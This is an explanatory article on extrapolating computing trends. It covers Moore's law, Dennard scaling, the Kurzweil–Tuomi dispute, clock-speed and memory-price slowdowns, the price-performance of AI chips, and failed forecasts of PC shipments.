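# Can growth in the world's computing be extrapolated? What trend data on devices and computing capacity show

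## What the trends measure and what extrapolation assumes

Computing is among the best-documented cases of long-lasting technological growth. For decades, engineers, statistical agencies and market researchers have counted chips, computers, phones, network connections and supercomputers, and many of the quantities they track have grown by a similar percentage each year. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Forecasters extrapolate these trends, which means they extend a pattern fitted to past data beyond the last data point. Some forecast only how many machines people will own or what the machines will cost. Others use the same trends to predict when machines will match human intelligence. The claim at issue is that computing grows regularly enough for anyone to predict its future, and perhaps that of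 machine intelligence, from a chart.

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil made the broadest version of the claim in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, writing that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace". In the opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, he argued that information technologies would encompass all human knowledge and proficiency within several decades. Kurzweil (2001) had already explained his reasoning in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, which proposed that progress accelerates because each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next. He argued that any single method, such as shrinking transistors, delivers exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and then another method takes over. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by speed per $1,000 and counted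 five such methods, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, but on this account computing would keep growing.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a recent argument of this form. It fits an exponential curve to AI capabilities from 2019 to 2025, finds a doubling about every seven months, and extends the curve to 2030. AI would then be roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, an increase of a little over twelve doublings. The paper adds that it is not yet known whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

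Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, replied to Kurzweil and other popular books because readers kept getting the impression that all information technologies grow roughly exponentially all the time. They agreed that exponential trends are surprisingly common and found that computations per dollar were still following one. But processor clock speed had stopped climbing, memory prices were falling more slowly, and floods in Thailand had interrupted the fall in hard-drive prices. They did not take Kurzweil's phrase "every aspect" literally, because he knew about clock speed. They attributed part of the dispute between Kurzweil and Ilkka Tuomi, a critic of claims about exponential computing trends, to the word "exponential", which Tuomi used strictly and Kurzweil used very loosely. Kurzweil then accused Tuomi of thinking that information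 technology was flat, which Tuomi had never claimed.

Strictly exponential growth fits the long-term data poorly. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011), a working paper, examined six long historical series on storage, bandwidth and speed of computation. It reports that the exponential hypothesis could be rejected in all six because growth had been faster than exponential. Kurzweil found the same pattern in his 49 machines, whose doubling time (the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate) fell from three years before 1950 to about one year by 2001. This supports his argument about the speed of progress, but it weakens the case for extrapolating at a constant growth rate.

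### Five quantities that all go by the name of computing

Much of the confusion about these trends comes from mixing up the quantities they measure. A device count is the number of machines. A connection count is the number of subscriptions or network addresses, which differs from the device count because one phone can carry two subscriptions and many machines have none. Computing capacity is the number of operations per second that a set of machines could carry out at full use. Price-performance is the capacity that a unit of money buys, adjusted for inflation. Use is the amount of computing the machines actually do.

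Counts and capacity are linked by a simple sum. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, who compiled an inventory of the world's information technology for 1986 to 2007, multiply the number of devices of each kind by the performance of one such device and add up the results:

$$C = \sum_i N_i \times P_i$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of devices of kind $i$ and $P_i$ the performance of each. A count alone can therefore understate or overstate the growth of capacity. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates on its *AI chips* page that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the computing capacity of those shipments doubled. The average chip shipped was thus about a fifth more powerful than in the previous quarter.

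Kurzweil preferred price-performance because he thought it captured every layer of innovation in a computer, not only the size of its transistors. Muehlhauser and Rieber thought this reasonable, since most people care about how much they can do per dollar. But price-performance doesn't measure how many dollars people spend. Capacity bought equals spending times price-performance, so a company that triples its chip budget triples the capacity it buys, even with no technical progress. Price-performance can also keep improving through a slump in which hardly anyone buys. A steep rise in capacity is therefore poor evidence of an equally steep rise in price-performance, and some of the steepest recent curves need to be checked for how much of the rise came from spending.

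Use is harder to measure than capacity and can be far below it. Hilbert and López give the example of four households with internet subscriptions of 1, 2, 3 and 4 megabits per second, for a total installed capacity of 10. Weighted by the hours people report spending online, the average falls to 0.5 megabits per second, and counting only the data actually transmitted, it is 0.3. For general-purpose computers, the kind a user can direct to any task, they put effective use at 6–9% of installed capacity over two decades. This overstates use, because they count every hour someone spends at a machine as an hour at full load. Naik (2014), in research notes on where the world's computation takes place, cites an estimate by Kurzweil of 0.1–1% for home computers. At any of these rates, use could grow more than tenfold without new machines.

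The word "capacity" doesn't specify a unit either. Epoch AI counts AI chips in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Sales* explains that it divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and that real-world performance can differ from such paper specifications. On an Epoch AI index that also includes memory and communication between chips, the capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, compared with 2.6 for capacity in 8-bit operations.

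"Moore's law" has referred to two different quantities. According to an article in *Communications of the ACM*, Gordon Moore maintained that the number of components doubled every 24 months, while his Intel colleague David House claimed that speed doubled every 18 months. Over ten years, doubling every 24 months gives a 32-fold increase, and doubling every 18 months gives about a hundredfold increase.

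### Stock and flow

Device counts and capacity can also be measured as either flows or stocks. *Flows, stocks and accounting rules* (United Nations, 2021), a chapter of the standard manual for national accounts, defines flows as the effects of events within a period and stocks as a position at a point in time. Shipments of computers in a year are a flow, while the installed base, the number of computers in use on a given date, is a stock. The stock at the end of a year equals the stock at its start, plus shipments, minus retirements.

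Annual sales and the installed base, the number of machines in use, can move in opposite directions. Suppose people use 100 million machines, buy 20 million a year and retire 10 million. If purchases drop to 15 million and retirements stay the same, sales have fallen by a quarter, but the installed base still grows by 5 million that year.

Retirements matter less to an estimate of the total stock when shipments grow quickly. Epoch AI does not explicitly subtract retired AI chips, because the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. If shipments grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest two years account for 84% of everything ever shipped. If they grow 10% a year, that share is 17%, and the estimate can depend heavily on a guess about how long people keep old machines.

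AI chips also take time to come into use after they are sold. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Assuming installation takes three months, the equivalent of about 16 million were in operation. Because the total is growing quickly, a three-month lag means that about a fifth of the capacity sold was not yet in use.

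### Exponential growth, doubling time and the fitted line

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant percentage per period. If it starts at $N_0$ and grows by a fraction $g$ each year, then after $t$ years it stands at

$$N(t) = N_0(1+g)^t = N_0e^{rt}, \qquad r = \ln(1+g)$$

where $r$ is the logarithmic growth rate. The doubling time is $\ln 2 / r$.

*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimates that the world's general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58% a year from 1986 to 2007. The doubling time at that rate is ln 2 / ln 1.58 = 0.693 / 0.457 = 1.52 years, or about 18 months. (Dividing 100 by 58 gives 21 months, which is wrong because it ignores compounding.) The paper's estimates of 28% annual growth for telecommunication and 23% for storage give doubling times of 34 and 40 months.

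Small differences in the growth rate compound. In their 2012 article, the same authors put the growth of general-purpose computing at 61% a year rather than 58%, which shortens the doubling time by less than a month. Over the 21 years of the inventory, though, growth of 58% a year multiplies capacity by about 15,000, and growth of 61% by about 22,000.

To estimate a growth rate from data, an analyst takes logarithms, which turn the exponential curve into a straight line:

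$$\ln N(t) = \ln N_0 + rt$$

The usual method picks the line that minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the data points. The slope of that line is the estimate of $r$. To forecast, the analyst reads the line at a later date and undoes the logarithm. Equal distances on a logarithmic scale represent equal ratios, so large errors can look small. On a chart that spans ten orders of magnitude, a machine with half the predicted performance lies only 3% of the chart's height below the line and appears to fit well.

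Growth need not be exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers growth that follows $\dot{A} = kA^r$, where $A$ is the level reached, $\dot{A}$ is its rate of increase, and $r$ now measures how strongly the level feeds back on that rate. Growth is exponential only if $r$ is exactly 1. If $r$ is below 1, the percentage growth rate declines over time, and if $r$ is above 1, $A$ would become infinite at a finite date. Economists call the exponential case a "knife-edge" for this reason. A straight line on a logarithmic chart may therefore fit a few decades of data well even if growth is not exponential over a longer period.

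The most important of those other curves is the S-curve, or logistic curve, which starts out exponential and slows as it nears a ceiling. The slowdown is hard to detect early. In the standard version, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached, so at a tenth of the ceiling the rate is only a tenth below its initial value, a drop that noisy data can easily hide. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) compares an S-shaped model of AI capability with the exponential trend that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, fits to its measurements. The exponential forecast rises ever faster up to 2029, while the S-shaped one levels off in the near future. The S-shaped model fits the past data better, but it has more adjustable parameters and, by the paper's own account, the comparison with METR's curve is not rigorous, so the fit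 alone does not settle which forecast is right.

### Four assumptions

Extrapolating a fitted trend assumes that the metric will keep measuring the same thing, that the causes of growth will persist, that growth is not close to a limit, and that the start date was not chosen to produce a particular trend. The following cases, from chips to the world's total computing capacity, test these assumptions.

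Extrapolating a series assumes that it will keep representing the thing of interest, and this can fail even when the figures are accurate. In the inventory by Hilbert and López, general-purpose computers held 41% of the world's computing capacity in 1986 but only 3% in 2007, by which time graphics processors had become dominant. An analyst who tracked only personal computers, servers and similar machines would have had correct figures for a shrinking share of the total. The assumption is even less secure when growth in computing is used to predict growth in intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows that exponential growth in effective computing power may bring linear growth in AI capabilities, exponential growth, "or anything in-between".

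People who agree on the past trend can disagree about its cause. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac of IBM, who called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals", but Kurzweil himself sees it as one instance of a much older evolutionary process. If Isaac is right, the trend lasts as long as companies can afford their goals and the goals are physically possible, whereas if Kurzweil is right, a new method arrives when the old one fails. The five successive methods so far are some evidence for Kurzweil's view, but somebody had to invent each one, and they don't guarantee a sixth.

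Ceilings can be physical, demographic or economic. Heat limited clock speed, the number of people limits phone sales, and budgets limit how long spending on chips can grow faster than the economy. Identifying the ceiling and estimating how far away it is does more to support a forecast than showing that a curve closely fits past data.

Of the four choices, the start date is the easiest to abuse, and it can mislead even careful forecasters. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Over three years, the first rate gives a 16-fold increase and the second a 216-fold one. Epoch AI does give a reason for splitting the trend there. In the 1986 to 2007 inventory, telecommunication capacity grew 28% a year overall, but 6% a year in the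 first seven years, 23% in the next seven and 60% in the last seven. Hilbert and López, whom Naik quotes, attribute the acceleration to the introduction of broadband. When Naik extended the 2007 figure to 2014, the long-run rate gave about five times the 2007 level, and the recent rate gave ten to fifty times. A forecaster who fits the trend from several start dates can at least report how much the results differ.

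## Chips: transistor counts, clock speed and memory prices

Gordon Moore's original forecast, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), was about manufacturing cost. He asked how many components (transistors, which are electronic switches, plus resistors and capacitors) a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also makes the chip more likely to contain a defect, and beyond some point the discarded chips raise the cost per component. The cheapest number in 1965 was about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975.

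According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his trend line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964. His forecast covered twice as many years as his data. He also argued from engineering that, at the line widths already in use, 65,000 components would fit into a quarter of a square inch, and he knew of no physical barrier to making such chips with few defects.

Ten years later, *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) broke this growth down by source. Since 1959 the largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely, for a combined factor of 640. Annual doubling over those 16 years required a factor of about 65,000, and Moore attributed the remaining factor of 100 to designs that wasted less of the surface. He thought better design could add at most another factor of four, so he predicted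 that by the end of the decade the count would double only every two years. This fits his figures for area and density, since a factor of 640 over 16 years is one doubling every 21 months.

This forecast was better than the first because Moore had separated the trend into its causes and found that one was running out. He also predicted chips with several million components within ten years. By the mid-1980s Intel had developed a one-megabit memory chip, which had about two million components, counting one transistor and one capacitor per bit.

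In 2002 Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the law had never been valid. He pointed out that no 65,000-component chip existed in 1975. Moore's last data point was a 16,384-bit memory chip, which he plotted at about 32,000 components but treated as having 64,000 in his calculation. After ten years of annual doubling, a factor-of-two error means the forecast was about a year early, which seems a respectable result.

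Tuomi's other objections are more serious. One is that Moore changed what he was counting. In 1965 he counted components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, and in 1975 he counted them on the most complex chip available. Another is that analysts can choose how to date a chip. A 16-kilobit memory chip belongs in 1976 if they use the year it became available, and in 1983 if they use the year shipments peaked. Moving points by seven years can make many uneven trends look steady.

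Intel's processors had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and 42 million in 2000, an average doubling time of 24 or 25 months, which is almost exactly Moore's revised rate. Tuomi found doubling times of about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after the 80386 processor of the 1980s, and 54 months across the early Pentium families. Counts then jumped when Intel began putting memory on the processor chip, which took one Celeron model from 7.5 million to 19 million transistors within a few months of 1998. The two-year rule therefore works as an average over three decades but would have been a poor guide to most five-year periods.

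### Why clock speed stopped rising

For a long time, smaller transistors also made processors faster. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, doubling roughly every 2.2 years. Chips could run faster without overheating because of a relationship that the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues described in 1974.

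The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) works through it for a typical generation, in which engineers divide every dimension of the transistor, and every voltage, by a factor $\kappa$ of about 1.4. Each transistor then takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip. Each also switches 1.4 times faster, so the clock can speed up by the same factor. Shorter wires have less capacitance, meaning that they need less charge to reach a given voltage. The energy of one switching event is proportional to capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls by $\kappa^3$, or about 2.7. The power per unit of chip area is

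$$\text{power density} = N \times C \times f \times V^2$$

where $N$ is the number of transistors per unit of area, $C$ the capacitance each one drives, $f$ the clock frequency and $V$ the supply voltage. One generation of scaling multiplies it by

$$\kappa^2 \times \frac{1}{\kappa} \times \kappa \times \frac{1}{\kappa^2} = 1$$

The new chip has twice the transistors, runs 1.4 times faster and gives off no more heat than the old one.

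The last term failed because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. At a constant voltage, power density rises by $\kappa^2$, so the chip produces twice as much heat per unit of area in each generation. The obstacle was leakage. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, which has to fall along with the supply voltage if the transistor is to stay fast. But a transistor with a low threshold never switches off completely, so it leaks current. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) placed the limit at the 90-nanometre generation, with a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts. Lowering both voltages further would have increased total power for the same performance. The insulating layer inside the transistor also could not get much thinner. The Shape of Code's blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*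 (2026) reports significant leakage once this layer is less than seven atoms thick.

The relationship had been weakening for years before it affected clock speeds. The National Research Council notes that manufacturers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s for compatibility, and that power density kept rising even after they began to lower the voltage. An analyst who looked only at clock speeds would have seen a healthy exponential trend and missed the rising heat, which was a reason to worry.

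Muehlhauser and Rieber date the break in clock speed growth to 2004 and The Shape of Code dates it to 2007, but in either case speeds settled at around 3.5 gigahertz.

Transistor counts kept rising because a chip can hold more transistors without running any faster. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Dennard and colleagues calculated that over two generations a modest cut in voltage would allow four times as many processors, each about 32% faster, at the same total power, if engineers could control the variation between transistors.

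More cores speed up only work that can be split among them. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, eight cores make it 4.7 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Work that applies the same operation to large amounts of data is much less affected by this limit. Since the mid-2000s, the transistor count has therefore been a weaker guide to how fast an ordinary program will run.

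### The roadmap that Kurzweil used

Chip makers and their suppliers used to publish a joint plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, with more than 800 contributors. The foreword to *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (2001) claims to predict the industry's main trends 15 years ahead. Kurzweil used the roadmap for the clock-speed chart in *The Singularity Is Near*. According to the chart's source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, the points from 1976 to 1999 come from data on personal computers and those from 2001 to 2016 come from the roadmap's 2002 update. The book came out in 2005, so even the chart's points for the years just before publication were projections.

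Updates made only smaller changes to the previous year's edition. Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, a lecture by the chairman of the roadmap's design group, gives the 2001 edition's clock speeds along with the supply voltages that it assumed for high-performance processors:

| Year | Projected clock speed (GHz) | Assumed supply voltage (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 2004 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
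| 2007 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 0.5 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 0.4 |

At 3.5 gigahertz, actual processors ran at about half the projected speed in 2007 and an eighth of it in 2016.

Clock speeds had been doubling every two years, and the roadmap forecast that they would double about every three years until 2010 and every five after that. Kahng also warned that the "speed knob" was running out. He explained that about half of the past gains had come from doing less work in each cycle, and designers were close to the practical limit of that method. The voltage column shows why even the reduced forecast was too high. It needed 0.7 volts by 2007, but leakage had already made it uneconomic to go much below 1 volt.

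It was also somewhat unclear whether the roadmap's numbers were requirements or predictions. Kahng listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the roadmap's tensions, and the industry called a requirement that nobody yet knew how to meet a "red brick". Kurzweil's chart showed these requirements as a continuation of the historical data.

Mollick (2006) describes Moore's law as the standard example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which companies make a prediction come true by adopting it as their production goal, but he found this reputation hard to reconcile with the law's actual performance. Clock speed is a difficult case for the prophecy theory, because the industry agreed on targets, published them and then missed them by a factor of eight. Shared goals may well have helped to keep transistor counts rising, but they could not remove the leakage that limited clock speed.

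### Memory and disks

Memory chips followed a more regular exponential than processors did, until their growth slowed. Muehlhauser and Rieber quote the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson, who describe 20 years in which the capacity of new chips for DRAM, a computer's main working memory, quadrupled every three years (59% a year). From 1998 capacity doubled only every two years (41% a year), and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once (19% a year). Extrapolating the old rate from 1998 to 2010 would have predicted a 256-fold increase, but capacity grew about 32-fold.

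Those figures are for bits per chip. Muehlhauser and Rieber's own chart of DRAM capacity per dollar shows a similar slowdown after many years of almost exactly exponential growth. SRAM, a faster and more expensive type of memory, fell steeply in price during the 1980s and more slowly afterwards.

Tuomi cites a price index for memory chips that suggests the slowdown began earlier. The index fell by about 41% a year in the late 1970s and 37% in the early 1980s, but by only 19% a year from 1986 to 1996. At these rates, the time memory prices took to halve rose from about 16 months to more than three years. Chip capacity was still quadrupling on schedule, so capacity data alone would have shown the slowdown a decade late.

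Prices also depend on supply and demand. Moore later recalled that demand in the 1984 slump was about a third of what customers had predicted, and that excess capacity made prices collapse. On a price chart, such a fall looks like technical progress. In 2025 and 2026, a shortage of memory chips raised their prices.

Hard disks show how a single event can break a trend. The cost per gigabyte had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat up to about 2014, where Muehlhauser and Rieber's data end. Companies such as the online backup service Backblaze had set their prices assuming that disks would keep getting cheaper, and some computing providers could not deliver at their planned prices. Muehlhauser and Rieber attribute the slowdown to the floods. The loss of some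 factories explains the price jump well enough, but it explains the several flat years afterward less well.

### What Tuomi and Kurzweil each got right

Tuomi mainly disputed the popular claim that computing power doubles, or its price halves, every 18 months. If transistor counts had grown at that rate from Intel's first processor in 1971, the Pentium 4 of 2000 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than it did. He also collected studies of quality-adjusted computer prices, most of which estimated what buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or speed. In most of the studies available by the early 1990s, adjusted prices fell by 20 to 30% a year.

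He mistakenly converted this into a halving time of 45 to 32 months, apparently by using the formula for a price that rises by 20 to 30% a year. A price that falls at those rates halves every 37 to 23 months. This is still slower than 18 months, so his conclusion holds, though the gap is smaller than he thought. In the same year, Gargini of Intel, in *The 2002 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS)*, put the historical fall in cost per function at 25 to 30% a year, which means halving every 29 to 23 months, also slower than the 18-month version.

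Some of Tuomi's evidence favours his opponents. Prices that halve every 18 months fall by 37% a year, and his memory price index fell at least that fast from 1974 to 1985. One study he cites found that quality-adjusted prices of desktop computers fell by 18% a year up to 1989, then by 34% a year, and by 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. So the popular claim was true of some products at some times. The fall in desktop prices was also speeding up at the end, which fits Kurzweil's view better than Tuomi's.

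These price studies are uncertain. Another study that Tuomi cites, covering nearly the same years as the 41% estimate, put the fall in PC prices at 17% a year. Over five years, a 41% annual fall cuts the price of a given computer by 93%, while a 17% annual fall cuts it by 61%. Any claim about the exact growth rate of price-performance before 2000 therefore depends heavily on which method the analyst trusts.

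Kurzweil answered Tuomi by comparing two computers. One, which he had used at MIT in 1967, cost several million dollars and ran 250,000 instructions per second. The other, which he had recently bought for $2,000, ran a billion. If the first machine cost $3 million and 36 years separated the two, price-performance improved about six-million-fold, doubling every 19 months even before adjusting for inflation. This is strong evidence of enormous progress, but two points cannot show that the rate was constant, which is what Tuomi disputed. Muehlhauser and Rieber's finding that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially rests on a better test, an inflation-adjusted series that continues for about a decade after clock speed stalled. They could not find the sources for Kurzweil's own series, which runs to 2010.

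According to Kurzweil, the total keeps growing while its parts slow down because companies switch to a new technology when the old one levels off. The resulting series of S-curves can add up to a long exponential. The switch from faster clocks to more cores is an example. Measurements by the researcher Jonathan Koomey fit this account. Computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009, across the change from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to chips.

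The data support this as a description of the past. It is weaker as a forecast, because somebody has to invent the next technology and each jump costs more. The price of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, so the market has to grow by around 19% a year to keep pace, and no market can outgrow the whole economy indefinitely.

Tuomi was right that the popular doubling times were wrong and that growth was irregular. His stronger claim, that Moore's law never described the industry, goes too far, because transistor counts on processors from 1971 to 2000 closely match a doubling every two years. Kurzweil was right to choose price-performance as the measure most likely to keep its trend when any one component stops improving. The evidence for his precise, century-long curve is much weaker than the evidence for its general direction.

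### What a dollar buys in AI chips

Epoch AI has extended the price-performance question to the chips that companies now buy for AI. For each quarter since the start of 2023 it divides the combined computing performance of all chips sold by the total amount spent on them:

$$\text{performance per dollar} = \frac{\sum_i \text{TPP}_i \times \text{units}_i}{\sum_i \text{price}_i \times \text{units}_i}$$

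TPP is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, which allows comparison of chips that work at different precisions. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars. The formula weights each type of chip by its share of spending, so a chip with high performance per dollar barely affects the result if few companies buy it. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100 did at its 2025 price, but it accounted for only $1.6 billion of about $60 billion in spending. The weighted average was 2.3 times the H100's level, close to the figure for Nvidia's GB300, which accounted for more than half of the spending.

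Epoch AI fitted an exponential to the 12 quarters and found that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. The longer-term trend is similar. The GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 was at its launch in 2016, which also implies a doubling roughly every 1.7 years.

Average performance per dollar grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. By the end of 2025 that move was largely complete, and the average rose by only 2 or 3% in the final quarter. Calculated from only the first and last quarters, growth is 40% a year rather than 49%. Three years of data with one major change of generation are not much to extrapolate from.

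The weighting also means the average can change without any technical progress. Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. A shift in spending from Nvidia's chips to Google's would therefore raise measured performance per dollar.

Over these three years performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold, while quarterly spending on the chips rose about 16-fold.

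## Personal computers and smartphones: shipments and machines in use

Sales of personal computers have been much less regular than the progress of the chips inside them. Annual shipments grew about fivefold between 1996 and 2011, fell by a quarter over the next five years, climbed back almost to their old peak during the pandemic, and then fell again.

Most of the figures come from two market research firms, IDC and Gartner, whose counts differ. *2025 Holiday PC Shipments Exceed Expectations as Vendors Accelerate Inventory Purchases* (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026) gives IDC's count for the last quarter of 2025 as 76.4 million PCs shipped, up 9.6% on a year earlier. Gartner (2026) counted 71.5 million, up 9.3%. The counts differ by 7% although the growth rates are nearly the same, so mixing the firms' figures can create a trend that neither of them found. IDC counted 78.5 million PCs in the third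 quarter of 2025, and a third firm, Omdia, counted 58.1 million a year later, according to Mynavi News' *世界PC出荷が約20%減、メモリ・SSDの価格高騰が直撃* (2026). Comparing these two counts gives a fall of 26%, but each firm found a fall of only 20 or 21% in its own figures.

The table below uses Gartner's figures up to 2005 and IDC's from 2011. The 2023 total is calculated from IDC's (2024) forecast for 2024 and the growth rate given with it. The last three rows are based on IDC's December 2026 forecast, as reported in Windows Central's *Think PC prices are bad now?*.

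| Year | PCs shipped (millions) | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 71 | Gartner |
| 2000 | 135 | Gartner |
| 2005 | 218 | Gartner |
| 2011 | 353 | IDC |
| 2016 | 260 | IDC |
| 2021 | 349 | IDC |
| 2023 | 260 | IDC |
| 2025 | 296 | IDC |
| 2026 (forecast) | 255 | IDC |
| 2027 (forecast) | 227 | IDC |

Shipments peaked in 2021 because people needed computers to work or study at home, and many of them then had no reason to buy another for years. The Standard's *Cool demand hurts computer shipments* reports that shipments fell 15% to 74.3 million in the third quarter of 2022. By 2023, annual shipments were back at their 2016 level.

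In March 2024 IDC forecast that PC shipments would grow 2.4% a year and reach 292 million in 2028. On IDC's current figures, shipments passed that level in 2025. Microsoft was ending support for Windows 10, which pushed owners to upgrade, and manufacturers were building up stock, at first because of tariffs. IDC now expects shipments in 2027 to be the lowest since 2005.

Smartphones went through a similar cycle in less time. Annual shipments first passed a billion in 2013, peaked at about 1.47 billion in 2016 and were almost the same in 2017. By 2025 they had fallen to 1.27 billion, about 14% below the peak.

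### The forecast of 518 million PCs

In early 2012, IDC's *PC Shipments Expected to Have Strong Second Half of 2012* reported 353.3 million PC shipments in 2011 and forecast 518.3 million for 2016, an increase of 8% a year. Manufacturers shipped about 260 million PCs in 2016, half the forecast.

IDC expected growth in PC shipments to speed up from 1.8% in 2011 to 9.5% in 2013, helped by Windows 8 and thinner laptops. Extrapolating the 2011 growth rate instead would have given 386 million shipments in 2016, which was almost 50% too high. Assuming no growth would have given a figure 36% too high. Both would have been closer than IDC's forecast, which was about 100% too high.

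Later in 2012 IDC raised its forecast for 2016 to more than 528 million PCs, according to International Business Times' *Worldwide PC Market To Grow 5% In 2012*. The first quarter had gone better than expected, but an IDC analyst attributed much of this to hard-disk makers recovering quickly from the floods in Thailand. That recovery explains one good quarter but is no reason to expect higher sales four years later.

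*PC Shipments to Grow 4.4 Percent in 2012* (Eddy, 2012) reported Gartner's forecast of 368 million PCs for that year, close to IDC's 371 million. Gartner (2014) later described the last quarter of 2013 as the seventh consecutive quarter of decline, so by its count the decline began in the second quarter of 2012, within weeks of both forecasts.

Tablets were one cause, and IDC had considered them. Its analyst Bob O'Donnell said that many consumers were holding off buying a PC because of devices like the iPad, but that surveys showed few people saw a tablet as a replacement for their PC. Both statements may well have been true, since a household that buys a tablet can reduce PC sales just by keeping its old PC for another year or two. Portable PCs, which compete most directly with tablets, accounted for 92% of the growth IDC expected.

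Gartner (2014) found that combined shipments of PCs, tablets and mobile phones still grew 4.8% in 2013, the worst year for PCs up to that point. An analyst who followed only PCs would have mistaken a shift to other devices for a fall in demand for computing.

Rich countries also had few new buyers left. In 2008 the United States, Western Europe, Japan and similar markets had 58% of the world's PCs in use and 15% of its population, according to the Gartner figures in MacRumors' *Gartner 1 billion PCs in use and counting* (2008). They had roughly 60 PCs per 100 people, compared with about 8 elsewhere. Shipments to mature markets had just fallen by almost 9% in a year, yet IDC expected them to rise by 28% between 2011 and 2016. It expected the other three-quarters of the growth in shipments to come from emerging markets, where a smartphone could serve as a cheaper first computer.

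Forecasters then predicted the end of the slump too early. In January 2014 Gartner's analysts said that the industry had bottomed out, and in July Gartner (2014) expected shipments to fall by only 2.9% that year, after a 9.5% fall in 2013. But IDC's *PC Shipment Decline Continued in First Quarter as Expected* (2016) reported that shipments were still falling in the first quarter of 2016, by 11.5% to 60.6 million. IDC's forecast for that quarter, made a few months ahead, was a fall of 11.3%, much closer than its four-year forecast, which was wrong by a factor of two.

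### Why sales can fall when the number of machines does not

How far sales can fall while the number of machines in use holds steady depends on how long people keep them. If the installed base is constant, every buyer is replacing an old machine, and

$$\text{annual shipments} = \frac{\text{installed base}}{\text{average lifetime}}$$

With a billion PCs in use and a lifetime of four years, manufacturers ship 250 million a year. If owners start keeping their PCs for five years, shipments fall by 20%, to 200 million, even though a billion PCs are still in use.

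Shipments can fall much further while owners are starting to keep their devices longer. Suppose owners move from a four-year lifetime to a five-year one by putting off half of their purchases for two years. Shipments drop from 250 million a year to 125 million for those two years, then return to 250 million for the next three, so the average over all five years is 200 million. Extrapolating from the two low years would lead an analyst to forecast a collapse, while starting from the recovery would hide the lasting decline in the average.

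When the installed base is growing, shipments also include machines for new users. In June 2008 Gartner estimated that more than a billion PCs were in use and that the number was growing by just under 12% a year. It also forecast that owners would replace just over 180 million PCs that year, about 16% of the base (De Maesschalck, 2008, *More than 1 billion PCs in use, 2 billion by 2014*). These figures imply a base of about 1.1 billion and about 130 million additional machines a year. Around two-fifths of sales therefore depended on growth in the base, so sales could fall even if that growth only slowed.

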